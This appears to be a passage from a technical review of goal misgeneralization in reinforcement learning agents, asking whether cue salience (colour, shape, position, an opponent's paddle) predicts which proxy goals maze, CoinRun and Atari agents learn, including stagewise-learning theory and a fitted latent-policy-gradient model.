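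Keys may be easier to recognize than chests, so salience could explain this. Langosco and colleagues instead suggest that the density of keys explains it, but that density depends on how skilled the agent is. A third possible explanation is that every key was worth a reward in training, because the mazes had more chests than keys. Even an agent that had learned the exact value of each object would have learned to collect every key.

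The agent's appearance-based mistakes are more suggestive. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. It was evidently responding to how keys look, since the displayed keys are useless to it. But this doesn't show that keys are easier to pick out than chests. Testing that would require changing how the objects look while keeping their numbers and uses the same, and Langosco and colleagues changed only the numbers.

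### Learning in stages

All the agents so far had finished training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed what agents learn along the way. They describe training as a trade-off between two quantities. One is regret, the return that a policy gives up compared with the best possible policy:

G = R_max − R

where R is the policy's expected return and R_max is the highest return that any policy can achieve. The other is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how complex a network is by how little room its weights have to vary. Suppose you nudge all the weights slightly at random. If most nudges leave the regret almost unchanged, many neighbouring networks do equally well and λ is low. If most nudges do damage, λ is high. More exactly, the volume of nearby weights whose regret is within ε of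 the network's own shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

when ε gets smaller. This is close to the argument that simple goals take up a larger region of possible networks, but it comes with a way to estimate the size of the region.

Elliott and colleagues proved their main result for an idealized Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates it after each episode. After n episodes, it favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

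F = nG + λ log n

The first term grows much faster than the second. A crude policy can therefore be ahead after a few episodes because it is simple, and fall behind later because of its regret. The learner switches from the simple policy to the complex one at the n* that satisfies

n* / log n* = (λ_complex − λ_simple) / (G_simple − G_complex)

As in Marty and colleagues' formula for classifiers, the learner never switches if the two solutions do equally well in training.

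To test whether this happens in real training, they used an open room of 11 by 11 cells containing a mouse and a piece of cheese. In some episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it was in a random cell. They trained a deep convolutional network with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that follows them. REINFORCE uses no critic, so the split between actor and critic in CoinRun can't arise. The room allows only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

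The networks moved through distinct stages. Regret stayed level for a long time and then dropped quickly, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. The table gives the average estimates from 25 networks trained with the cheese in a random cell in 60 per cent of episodes. The column on what the policy needs to observe follows from how Elliott and colleagues define each stage.

| Stage | What the mouse does | What the policy needs to observe | Average λ |
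|---|---|---|---|
| Up and left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | Nothing | 28 |
| Corner | Takes a shortest path to the top left corner, through the cheese if possible | Whether the mouse is at the top or left edge, and whether the cheese is straight above it or straight to its left | 126 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | Where the cheese is relative to the mouse, in every direction | 329 |

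The difference in λ between the corner stage and the cheese stage is about 203. If the corner policy's regret were 0.1 higher than the cheese policy's (a made-up figure, where collecting the cheese at once is worth 1), the idealized learner would switch after about 20,000 episodes. If it were 0.01 higher, the switch would come after about 250,000. A proxy that loses little reward can therefore persist for a long time.

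In one of the runs, the mouse would still have been heading for the corner if training had stopped after 2,000 updates. Elliott and colleagues compare this to goal misgeneralization, since a designer who wanted the mouse to find the cheese would have got a mouse that went to the corner. But with the 60 per cent mixture, a mouse following the corner policy can collect the cheese in only about 58 per cent of training episodes, including those where the cheese is on its way. Unlike in goal misgeneralization, anyone watching the reward would see that something was wrong, and more training would fix it.

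If the cheese is always in the corner, on the other hand, the corner policy has no regret, so the mouse has no reason to change however long it trains. Langosco and colleagues' Maze I is an example. The network with the 5-by-5 region is probably close to this case, and according to the forum post on it, its mixed behaviour was not due to too little training. Stopping early can explain an agent's proxy goal only if more training on the same data would have corrected it.

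The corner stage also depended on settings unrelated to how the room looks. Elliott and colleagues varied the share of random cheese and the discount factor γ, with 14 or 15 seeds for each of 12 combinations. With γ at 0.99 and the cheese in a random cell in 60 or 70 per cent of episodes, the networks skipped the corner stage and went straight from "up and left" to the cheese. This makes sense because moving up and left at random mainly wastes time against the walls, and when γ is close to 1, delay reduces the discounted reward only slightly. The agent therefore gains little by learning a quicker route to the corner. Salience is a property of the cues, so changing these settings would not have changed a ranking by salience, even though it removed the proxy.

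They fitted a formula to the completed runs, with one term for the share of random cheese and one for 1/(1 − γ). It gave the number of updates before the corner stage with an error of at most 9.1 per cent. Because this error comes from the same runs, it does not show how accurate the formula would be for new agents.

Their theory has other gaps that limit its use for forecasting. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out the exact relationship between the idealized learner and ordinary training, so the observed match between the two supports the theory but doesn't follow from it. Estimates of λ also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 85 for the cheese stage. In every run, λ drifted down during that stage although the policy hardly changed. λ therefore depends partly on how a network implements a policy, and you can't yet determine the complexity of "go to the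 corner" before training a network that does it.

Even so, this is the best evidence that agents learn simpler policies first, though it is much weaker evidence about salience. The input marks the cheese, the mouse and the walls each in its own channel, so the network did not have to find the cheese in a picture. The cheese could hardly have been easier to detect, yet the first policy did not depend on it. Going to the cheese was harder to learn because the right move depends on the relative positions of the mouse and the cheese, which would be true however conspicuous the cheese was.

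### Is "go right" a cue at all?

A cue is a property of what the agent observes, and an agent can go right without observing anything. Constants in a network's last layer can make "right" its most probable action whatever the picture shows, and the network can use the picture only to time its jumps. The policy in the "up and left" stage uses no cue at all. The CoinRun agent does have to deal with obstacles, but at the permeable wall it kept moving right in a place that it could never have entered in training, which fits a policy that needs no cue to choose its direction.

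In CoinRun, a fixed preference for one direction is right at nearly every step. Image classifiers have no close equivalent. If the labels are balanced, giving every picture the same label does no better than chance, so a classifier has to use some cue to reduce its errors. The research on classifiers compares cues with each other and doesn't show how a cue competes with a habit that needs no cue.

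The measures of salience don't help much here either. The correct direction is the same in every frame of the training levels, so a probe for it would have a code length close to zero. This wouldn't show that direction is the most extractable cue, because the code length would reflect the constant answer rather than how the network processes the levels.

The corner of a maze is different, because the mouse can't get there by repeating one move. It has to find a way through the walls, and the mazes vary in size, so the top right square isn't always at the same point on the screen. Grietzer notes that identifying this square takes sophisticated computation over the whole maze, whereas the cheese is a distinct object in the picture. The results for the networks trained with the smallest regions contradict what someone could reasonably have predicted from this, that the cheese would be the easier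 cue.

None of these studies measured, before training, how easy a position or direction cue would be to learn. Langosco and colleagues explained the CoinRun and Maze I results only after seeing them. Mini and colleagues' weights predict a trained network's choices in new mazes, but not what another network will learn. Elliott and colleagues estimated λ from networks that had already reached each stage. A measurement taken before training might well have favoured the corner in the maze. In CoinRun, a forecaster who ranked only the coin and the wall would have omitted the actor's policy.

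## When two visual marks identify the target, which does the agent follow?

In another experiment, Maze II, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so position could not help identify the target. They then replaced the line with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, making the agent choose between the original shape and the original colour. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases, excluding those where the only route to the gem ran through the red line.

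The agent's reliance on colour seemed similar to that of Scimeca and colleagues' image classifiers, which used colour even though shape was just as reliable. But Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines rather than gems, and the task doesn't show which the designer meant.

### Could the agent see the line?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce the result with the original code and found that the line or gem was sometimes missing from the images given to the network. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the network, so each square in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time.

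An agent could therefore reach the gem more often without preferring it. Suppose an agent has no preference, heads for whichever object it can see, and picks at random when it sees both or neither. If the gem is visible 80 per cent of the time and the line 50 per cent, it will choose the gem 65 per cent of the time. That is well short of 89 per cent, so visibility probably doesn't explain the whole result. But when the objects survived the shrinking, they took up only one to four pixels, which leaves very little shape to recognize, so the test often compared an intact cue with a nearly destroyed one.

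Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version with a fixed 5 by 5 maze in which both objects stayed visible. They removed dead ends, so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other, and redrew the objects in matching colours, because the original gem and line had been slightly different yellows. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent trained this way also preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the preference did not depend on the line being hidden.

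### A hundred agents and three lines

They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed between agents. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. To check that the agents were still capable, they counted the steps taken to reach an object. Trained agents took 4 steps on average, while an agent moving at random took 96.

They used an invisible object to measure accidental contact, as in the CoinRun experiments. An agent heading for the yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference. But an agent that cannot see the red line would also score about 80 per cent for the gem, because it would touch the line only by accident. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent strongly prefers the gem or cannot see the red line.

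With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents stayed capable and strongly preferred the gem, although several had no preference. With a green line instead, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their capability.

If the agents had learned "go to yellow things", changing the line from red to green should have made no difference, since neither is yellow. If they had learned "go to lines", they should have chosen the red line too.

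### One colour channel at a time

The network receives a colour picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue, so a yellow line on a black background looks the same in the red and green channels and doesn't appear in the blue one. An agent can find the line using only the red channel or only the green one. The table shows what two such agents would see in the tests, again on a black background.

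| Test | Agent that reads only red | Agent that reads only green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both objects; the line looks exactly like the training target | Only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Only the gem | Both objects; the line looks exactly like the training target |
| Red line or green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

An agent that reads only the green channel can't tell colours apart, because it sees only how bright things are in that channel. It would still appear to follow colour in the first row and shape in the second.

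The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this had made the results for the red and green lines so different, so they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for the two lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

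If the choice of channel explains the apparent preference for colour, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A regression across the 100 agents supported this, with one preference accounting for 56 per cent of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56), though Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but preferred the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

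The regression uses an agent's behaviour in one test to account for its behaviour in another, so it can't predict what an untrained agent will do. The change of background is better evidence, because the difference between red and green could have persisted. As the researchers expected, the difference disappeared on grey backgrounds, which make the lines visible in all three channels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also report a result they cannot explain. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the target appears only in the red channel, and tested them with a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line looks exactly like the training target in the red channel, so agents that read only that channel should choose it. About half of the agents went for the gem instead. Some may have learned to avoid anything that appears in the green channel. That would fit another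 observation, that in some tests the same group of agents touched blue and green lines less often than they would have by accident. The researchers suggest that these agents may have taken the lines for walls.

### Salience depends on the input

"Colour is easier than shape" describes how people see pictures. To predict what these agents will follow, a forecaster would need to measure how well the target stands out from the background in each colour channel. On black backgrounds, the yellow line stands out equally in red and green, so the best forecast is a roughly even chance of an agent following either channel, depending on the seed. On textured backgrounds, the target may stand out more in one channel, and more of the agents should then make the same choice. A forecaster could check this before training, using only the pictures, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek analysed the textures after seeing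 the agents' choices.

Many agents that play Atari video games receive only greyscale images. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, trained PPO agents on such images, so recolouring an object changed only its brightness. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy blocks, turning the paddle and ball red cut the agents' typical score from 391 to 4. When all the blocks were turned red instead, the typical score was 413. The agents evidently depended on the brightness of the paddle or the ball, but a forecaster who ranked "colour" against "shape" would have included a cue that the network never received.

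### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. White appears in all three color channels, which gives the agents more ways to solve the task.

Only one of the 512 agents was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. This agent chose the exact colour of its training target over the shape, as most agents had done when choosing between a yellow gem and a red line. The colour channels may explain the reversal, because a yellow line appears in two of the three channels that a white line uses, so most agents could presumably detect it.

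Two other agents did not prefer the white line from their training over a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random when each line appeared in only one color channel.

The researchers searched a large set of results for unusual agents, so finding some isn't surprising. But they tested each preference on 1,000 levels, so a strong preference is very unlikely to be a fluke of measurement. If one in 512 agents behaves like the one that chose the white gem, someone who trains 10 agents has about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least one, and someone who trains 100 has about an 18 per cent chance. Langosco and colleagues found consistent behaviour across several seeds, but with so few seeds they could identify only typical behaviour. A forecast based on salience would also be about the typical agent.

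### Training can create a preference for shape

The agents in the maze experiments had only one target to learn. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) varied what an agent learned alongside an ambiguous target. Their agent received a one-word instruction in a simulated room with two objects, and earned a reward for bumping into the object that matched the word. Some words named shapes, regardless of colour, and others named colours, regardless of shape.

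A few nonsense words were ambiguous. "Dax", for example, always referred to a black pencil in training, and the agent never saw black or pencils in any other context, so both cues predicted the target equally well. In the conflict test, the researchers gave the instruction "dax" and offered, say, a blue pencil and a black fork.

They compared three training regimes:

- Eight colour words and no shape words produced a strong preference for colour.
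- Eight colour words and eight shape words also produced a preference for colour.
- Twenty shape words and no colour words produced a preference for shape.

The second regime is the closest to a direct test of salience. Training rewarded attention to colour and shape equally, and the agent still favoured colour. Hill and colleagues suggest this may be because the agent receives colour directly in its input but has to work out shape. Their suggestion agrees with the results on classifiers, but it remains an explanation after the fact because they did not measure how easy either cue was to learn. The preference for colour also isn't a general rule, since Brown and Young later found that shape often outweighs colour in their mazes.

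In the third regime, training overturned the preference for colour. A measurement of the untrained network would presumably have favoured colour under all three regimes, and so been wrong about the third. Lim and colleagues' dog-and-cat classifiers also switched cues after earlier training on photographs, but measuring the pretrained network again would have revealed the switch. Hill and colleagues' agent learned the shape words and the ambiguous words in the same training, so there was no later starting point to measure. The forecaster has to consider everything the agent will be rewarded for, including tasks in which the two cues don't compete.

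The shape-only regime had more words than the colour-only one, so it isn't clear how many shape words the reversal requires. The published curves also come from the best 5 of 16 training runs, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary run would develop each preference.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Atari's Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in a recording of random play. An agent can therefore learn where to put its own paddle by watching either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

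While building agents whose decisions people can inspect, Delfosse and colleagues found that their Pong agent based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Their agents receive a list of objects with their positions, and each agent's final policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those positions.

To test this, they hid the opponent's paddle but left it in play. The decision-tree agents and ordinary agents trained on pixels both fell to the level of random play. Maps of the parts of the picture that most influenced the pixel-based agents had not revealed this reliance on the opponent's paddle, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

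A second version of the game makes the two cues disagree, whereas hiding the paddle only removes one. In this version, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball, so its height no longer matches the ball's. Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent on it. A game goes to 21, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. The score fell from 18 in the original game to −15 for agents trained with PPO, and from 19 to −15 for those trained with DQN, a method that estimates the value of each action. Human players did better in this version than in the original.

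The exception was IMPALA, a method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. Its agents were weaker to begin with, but their score fell only from 9 to 6, which is within the margin of error. Blüml and colleagues suspect that the training method helped. Some agents learn the shortcut and others don't, even when trained on the same game, so whether an agent learns it depends on more than the pictures.

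The decision-tree agents also took the shortcut, although they received the positions of both objects as numbers and did not have to find them in the picture. Their shortcut therefore can't be explained by the salience of the paddle, which is larger than the ball and should be easier to find. Delfosse and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the ball's flickering on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue. If so, the agents followed the paddle at least partly because it was more predictive.

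Reliance on the opponent's paddle was easy to correct. When Delfosse and colleagues retrained the decision-tree agents without the opponent in their list of objects, the agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In another experiment, the researchers added a reward for keeping the agent's own paddle near the height of the ball, and the agents no longer relied on the opponent. The pictures hadn't changed, so the reward must have changed which cue the agents used.

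### A proxy goal or a mistake about the target?

Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong agents as pursuing a side goal rather than the intended one. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, say instead that the agents use the opponent's vertical position to estimate where the ball is. On this view, the agents have the intended goal of returning the ball but take a perceptual shortcut, meaning that they use a convenient cue to estimate something the goal depends on.

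A drop in score when the opponent stops moving doesn't show which goal the agent has learned. An agent whose goal is to stay level with the opponent would put its paddle in the wrong place, but so would an agent whose goal is to hit the ball and that locates the ball by watching the opponent.

The agents' scoring in the ordinary game is more informative. According to Delfosse and colleagues, a player normally scores by hitting the ball with the outer edge of the paddle, because the opponent easily returns a flat shot from the middle. An agent that only kept level with the opponent should hit mostly flat shots and score few points, yet the trained agents won most of the points they played. This favours the perceptual shortcut, though not decisively, because an agent that always stayed a few pixels above or below the opponent might also hit the ball with the edge.

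The answer also affects whether the failure counts as goal misgeneralization, which requires the agent to remain competent at something. If the opponent is invisible, the agent has no paddle to follow and plays badly, which looks like a loss of capability. But if the opponent is visible and motionless, an agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's could be described as competently pursuing a proxy goal. The same policy could therefore count as either kind of failure, depending on the test.

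Maze II has the same ambiguity. The agent may pursue yellow things, or it may pursue the line and mistake the gem for it. Reaching an object ends the episode, so there is no later behavior that could distinguish the two. Some agents lost capability when the line was blue, which suggests a problem with detecting the target, since an agent firmly pursuing yellow things should have had no trouble reaching the gem.

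Mistaking one object for another is the easier failure to predict. Deciding which object in a picture is the target is similar to classification, so salience measures from classifiers have a reasonable chance of working. They are less likely to work for the mouse in Maze I, whose network had located the cheese but often sent the mouse to the corner anyway.

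## Can an agent's preferences be forecast from fitted cue weights?

If an agent goes to whatever looks most like its target, knowing how strongly each colour and shape drives learning should help predict which objects it will choose. Brown and Young came closest to testing this when they used fitted salience weights to forecast the choices of their 298 maze agents.

### The agents and their choices

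Each maze was an 8 by 8 grid in which every square had a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. The agent and the target started in random squares, so the agent could not identify the target by its position. Each square was 16 pixels wide in the picture, compared with two or three pixels in Langosco and colleagues' largest mazes. Each agent used a convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters, which Brown and Young trained with PPO from random initial weights.

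The training targets came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). When the target is a red cross and nothing else is in the maze, its colour and shape identify it equally well. Some agents trained on a single target, while others went on to a second stage, usually with a different target. In some training regimes, the maze also contained a distractor, an object other than the target.

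For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested every agent on every pair and recorded how often it reached one object, the other, or neither.

They summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Every object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent picks object A over object B is

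P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A gap of 100 points means the agent picks the higher-rated object 64 per cent of the time. Reaching neither object counts as a third option, with its score set to zero. Most objects scored below zero on average, so the agents typically ignored them.

The scores would fit badly if an agent's choices were inconsistent, for example if it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of each agent's pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object correctly in 89.7 per cent of cases, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. This doesn't show whether an agent wants crosses or mistakes other crosses for its target, because one score per object would describe either kind of agent equally well.

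### Which colours and shapes carry over

An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained on a red diamond instead strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Brown and Young compared the cues by averaging each cue's score over the agents whose target had that cue, using only agents with one training stage and no distractor. Shapes tended to score higher than colours. The cross scored highest, and black, which is also the colour of the walls, scored lowest. Agents trained on black targets relied on shape instead.

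These averages cover very few agents, at most three for each shape and four for each colour. Brown and Young trained one agent per regime, and three colours and four shapes make only 12 possible targets.

### What an earlier target leaves behind

One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young found that such preferences persisted across the two-stage regimes. For each cue that appeared only in the first target, they compared agents trained on that cue with agents whose training differed only in having another cue in its place. The agents trained on the cue valued it much more.

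An earlier target can also stop an agent from learning a new preference. When an agent trained on another red object and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. The training curves suggest that this happens because an agent that already goes to red things will find the red cross without attending to its shape. Reward usually dropped when the target changed and then recovered quickly, but in some regimes it didn't drop, because the new target had a cue that the agent already pursued.

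If the two targets shared a cue, reversing their order could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the targets had nothing in common. They call the agents' values path dependent and link the persistence to primacy bias, the outsized influence of early experience on reinforcement learning agents.

### The latent policy gradient model

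Brown and Young's model, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the network's millions of parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. It describes each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for the object's own colour and shape and a 0 everywhere else. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where w is the list of ten numbers that training changes. The saliency matrix S is a 10 by 10 table that stays the same throughout training and is shared by all the agents. It determines how quickly each cue gains value and how much training on one cue affects the others. An object's value is always the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape.

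The values determine the choices. If an agent faces objects a and b, the model's probability that it reaches a is

P(a) = exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

To simulate training on a target without a distractor, the model raises

J = p + τh(p)

in small steps, where p = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)) is the probability of reaching the target. The second term, h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is largest when p is one half, so it stops p from rising all the way to 1. The constant τ sets how strong this brake is. Each step changes w by

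∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

The change shrinks to zero when the target's value reaches 1/τ. Until then, w always moves in the direction Sᵀφ, which depends on the target's colour and shape. If training continues until the value settles, the result is

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

where v_old is the target's value at the start of the stage. Geometrically, this is a projection. Many settings of w would give the target a value of 1/τ, and training moves to the nearest one. A second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced and changes it no more than the new target requires, so the old preferences mostly survive.

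The formula also explains why early targets can block new preferences. If the new target already has a high value because of a cue it shares with the old one, 1/τ − v_old is small, so training on the new target changes little.

In the model, a distractor adds a term that lowers the value of the distractor's cues. If the target is a red cross and the distractor is a red plus, the value of red falls because red no longer helps to tell the two apart.

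Brown and Young fitted S by simulating the training of each agent, comparing the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjusting S, τ and a common starting value for w to reduce the error. S has 55 adjustable entries, so the model has 57 fitted numbers for about 82,000 combinations of agent and object pair.

### Working out a forecast

If w starts at zero, training on a target with cues φ gives another object, with cues φ′, the value

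v′ = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

The table SSᵀ therefore shows how much training on one cue raises the value of another. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly each cue drives learning. These are the published entries for five of the ten cues:

| | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.477 | −0.414 | 0.352 | 0.587 |
| Blue | −0.477 | 4.838 | −0.125 | 0.250 | 0.437 |
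| Cross | −0.414 | −0.125 | 8.882 | −0.792 | −1.025 |
| Diamond | 0.352 | 0.250 | −0.792 | 3.500 | 0.903 |
| Plus | 0.587 | 0.437 | −1.025 | 0.903 | 6.115 |

The fitted τ is 0.698, so training stops when the target's value is 1/0.698, or about 1.43. Suppose the target is a red cross. The bottom of the fraction adds the four entries that pair red and cross with red and cross:

4.516 + 8.882 − 0.414 − 0.414 = 12.570

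For a blue cross, the sum in the numerator covers the entries that pair blue and cross with red and cross, and comes to 7.866. The blue cross's value is therefore 1.43 × 7.866 / 12.570, or about 0.90. For a red plus, the sum is 3.664 and the value is about 0.42. If the agent reaches one of the two, the model predicts that it will be the blue cross about 62 per cent of the time, which is 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.90 − 0.42))).

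For an agent trained on a red diamond, a blue diamond is worth about 0.60 and a red plus about 1.04, so the agent should choose the blue diamond only about 39 per cent of the time. Under the model, the first agent should therefore tend to follow shape and the second colour, although their training differs only in the target's shape.

Brown and Young's fitted starting value for each entry of w was −0.372 rather than zero. Including it raises the first forecast to about 83 per cent and lowers the second to about 33 per cent. The preferred object stays the same in both cases, but the strength of the preference depends on the starting value as well as the salience table.

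The same arithmetic shows what happens over two stages. The values below again start from zero, and an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

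The cross has a fitted weight of 0.82 when it comes first and 0.36 when it comes second. An agent that has already learned to value red from the diamond doesn't need to value the cross as much.

### Colour against shape

In the full table, the cross is the most salient cue (8.88), followed by the ring (6.14), the plus (6.12), blue (4.84), red (4.52) and the diamond (3.50). Three shapes therefore outrank every colour, but red and blue outrank the diamond. Brown and Young describe black as the weakest cue overall, although the hollow diamond is slightly lower in their table (1.45, against 1.59 for black).

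Langosco and colleagues' Maze II agent followed colour, and so did Hill and colleagues' agent under two of its three training regimes. Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, and cite earlier research that found such networks sorted objects by shape. But Scimeca and colleagues' convolutional network relied on colour. These results conflict only if we assume that colour has one fixed salience and shape has another. A thin line a few pixels long may be a weak shape cue, and a 16-pixel cross a strong one. Salience also depends on the background, as black targets among black walls show. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced an apparent preference for colour to the particular colour channel the agents used.

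A forecaster applying Scimeca and colleagues' ranking to these mazes would have predicted that the agents always preferred colour. According to Brown and Young's fitted weights, that prediction would have been right for red and blue diamonds but wrong for red and blue crosses, pluses and rings.

The off-diagonal entries suggest another problem with ranking cues by name. Training on a diamond raises the value of a circle (1.28) but does almost nothing for a hollow diamond (−0.003). Training on a ring raises the value of the hollow diamond (0.73) more than that of the circle (0.25). The networks may have responded more to whether a shape was filled in than to its outline. A forecaster who listed the candidate cues as "diamond" and "red" would have missed this one.

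### How accurate the forecasts were

Brown and Young measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities of the three outcomes match the observed rates exactly. They compared their model with four variations:

- Simultaneous ignores the order of the stages.
- Quadratic allows special values for combinations of cues, but removes the effect of training on one cue on the value of another.
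- Diagonal S also removes this effect, so each cue has just one salience weight.
- Memoryless uses only the last stage of training.

The baseline is a uniform guess over the three outcomes. The held-out column below gives the results of fitting each model to three quarters of the training regimes and testing it on the rest, repeated four times. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Fitted numbers | Held-out regimes | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
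|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Simultaneous | 57 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Quadratic | 67 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| Diagonal S | 12 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Memoryless | 57 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Uniform guess | 0 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The last two columns are the most impressive because their test regimes differ in kind from those used for fitting. A model never fitted to a two-stage agent still had about half the error of a uniform guess. Someone could therefore train a set of agents on single targets, which takes relatively little compute, and use them to forecast what longer training would produce.

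On held-out regimes, diagonal S achieves about 88 per cent of the full model's improvement over a uniform guess, using only ten salience weights and two other numbers, so most of the forecasting success doesn't depend on the more complicated interactions between cues.

When Brown and Young fitted the full model to all the agents, the error was 0.151. Assigning each agent its own values for every colour and shape, based on its actual choices, reduced the error only to 0.125, the lowest possible for a model that adds a colour value to a shape value. With a separate value for each object, the error fell to 0.092, so the agents also had some preferences for particular combinations of colour and shape that a sum can't represent.

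Ignoring the order of the stages raised the error on held-out regimes by only 0.002, less than the standard error of either figure. The Memoryless model did much worse, so it matters a great deal whether an agent ever trained on blue diamonds, but usually much less whether it did so first or second. Order mattered more when the model was fitted only to single-stage agents. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

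They also counted how often the model correctly predicted which object an agent preferred. It did so 87.7 per cent of the time when they kept "neither" as a third outcome, and 79.0 per cent when they dropped it and rescaled the other two probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling can't change which object the model gives the higher probability, so the difference must come from which pairs count as near-ties. For example, if an agent reaches one object in 4 per cent of episodes and the other in 2 per cent, the gap is only 2 percentage points, but rescaling changes the figures to 67 and 33 per cent. The 79.0 per cent figure presumably includes many more pairs in which the agent seldom went for either object.

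The lower figure is probably the fairer comparison with the 89.7 per cent for Elo scores, since the Elo prediction also leaves out "neither". Both of the model's accuracy figures come from agents used to fit it, but the error was nearly the same on held-out regimes, so overfitting probably did not inflate them much.

### What the accuracy doesn't settle

High accuracy over all 276 pairs is weaker evidence for salience than it seems, because many of the pairs can be predicted without salience weights. For an agent whose only target was a red cross, three of the other objects share the target's shape and five share its colour, so only 15 pairs set shape against colour. In another 143 pairs, one object is either the target itself or shares a cue with it, while the other object shares less. For example, the agent will prefer a red ring to a blue plus whatever the weights are, because the ring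 shares the target's colour and the plus shares neither cue.

The obvious comparison is a model that includes information about the agent's training but gives every colour and shape equal salience. None of Brown and Young's four variations does this, so their results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from differences in salience and how much from information about the target's appearance. Reporting the accuracy separately for the conflict pairs would also help.

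Each training regime had only one agent, trained with one seed. Brown and Young argue that the many related regimes partly make up for this, since the same cues appear in different combinations. Their argument is reasonable for estimating average salience, but the regimes can't show how much two agents trained the same way with different seeds would differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that retraining with another seed could change an agent's preference, so some of the remaining error may come from chance variation that no model could predict.

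All the agents also used the same type of network and the same training method, in the same kind of maze. Brown and Young suggest that salience and earlier targets might matter less after much longer training, but they did not test this.

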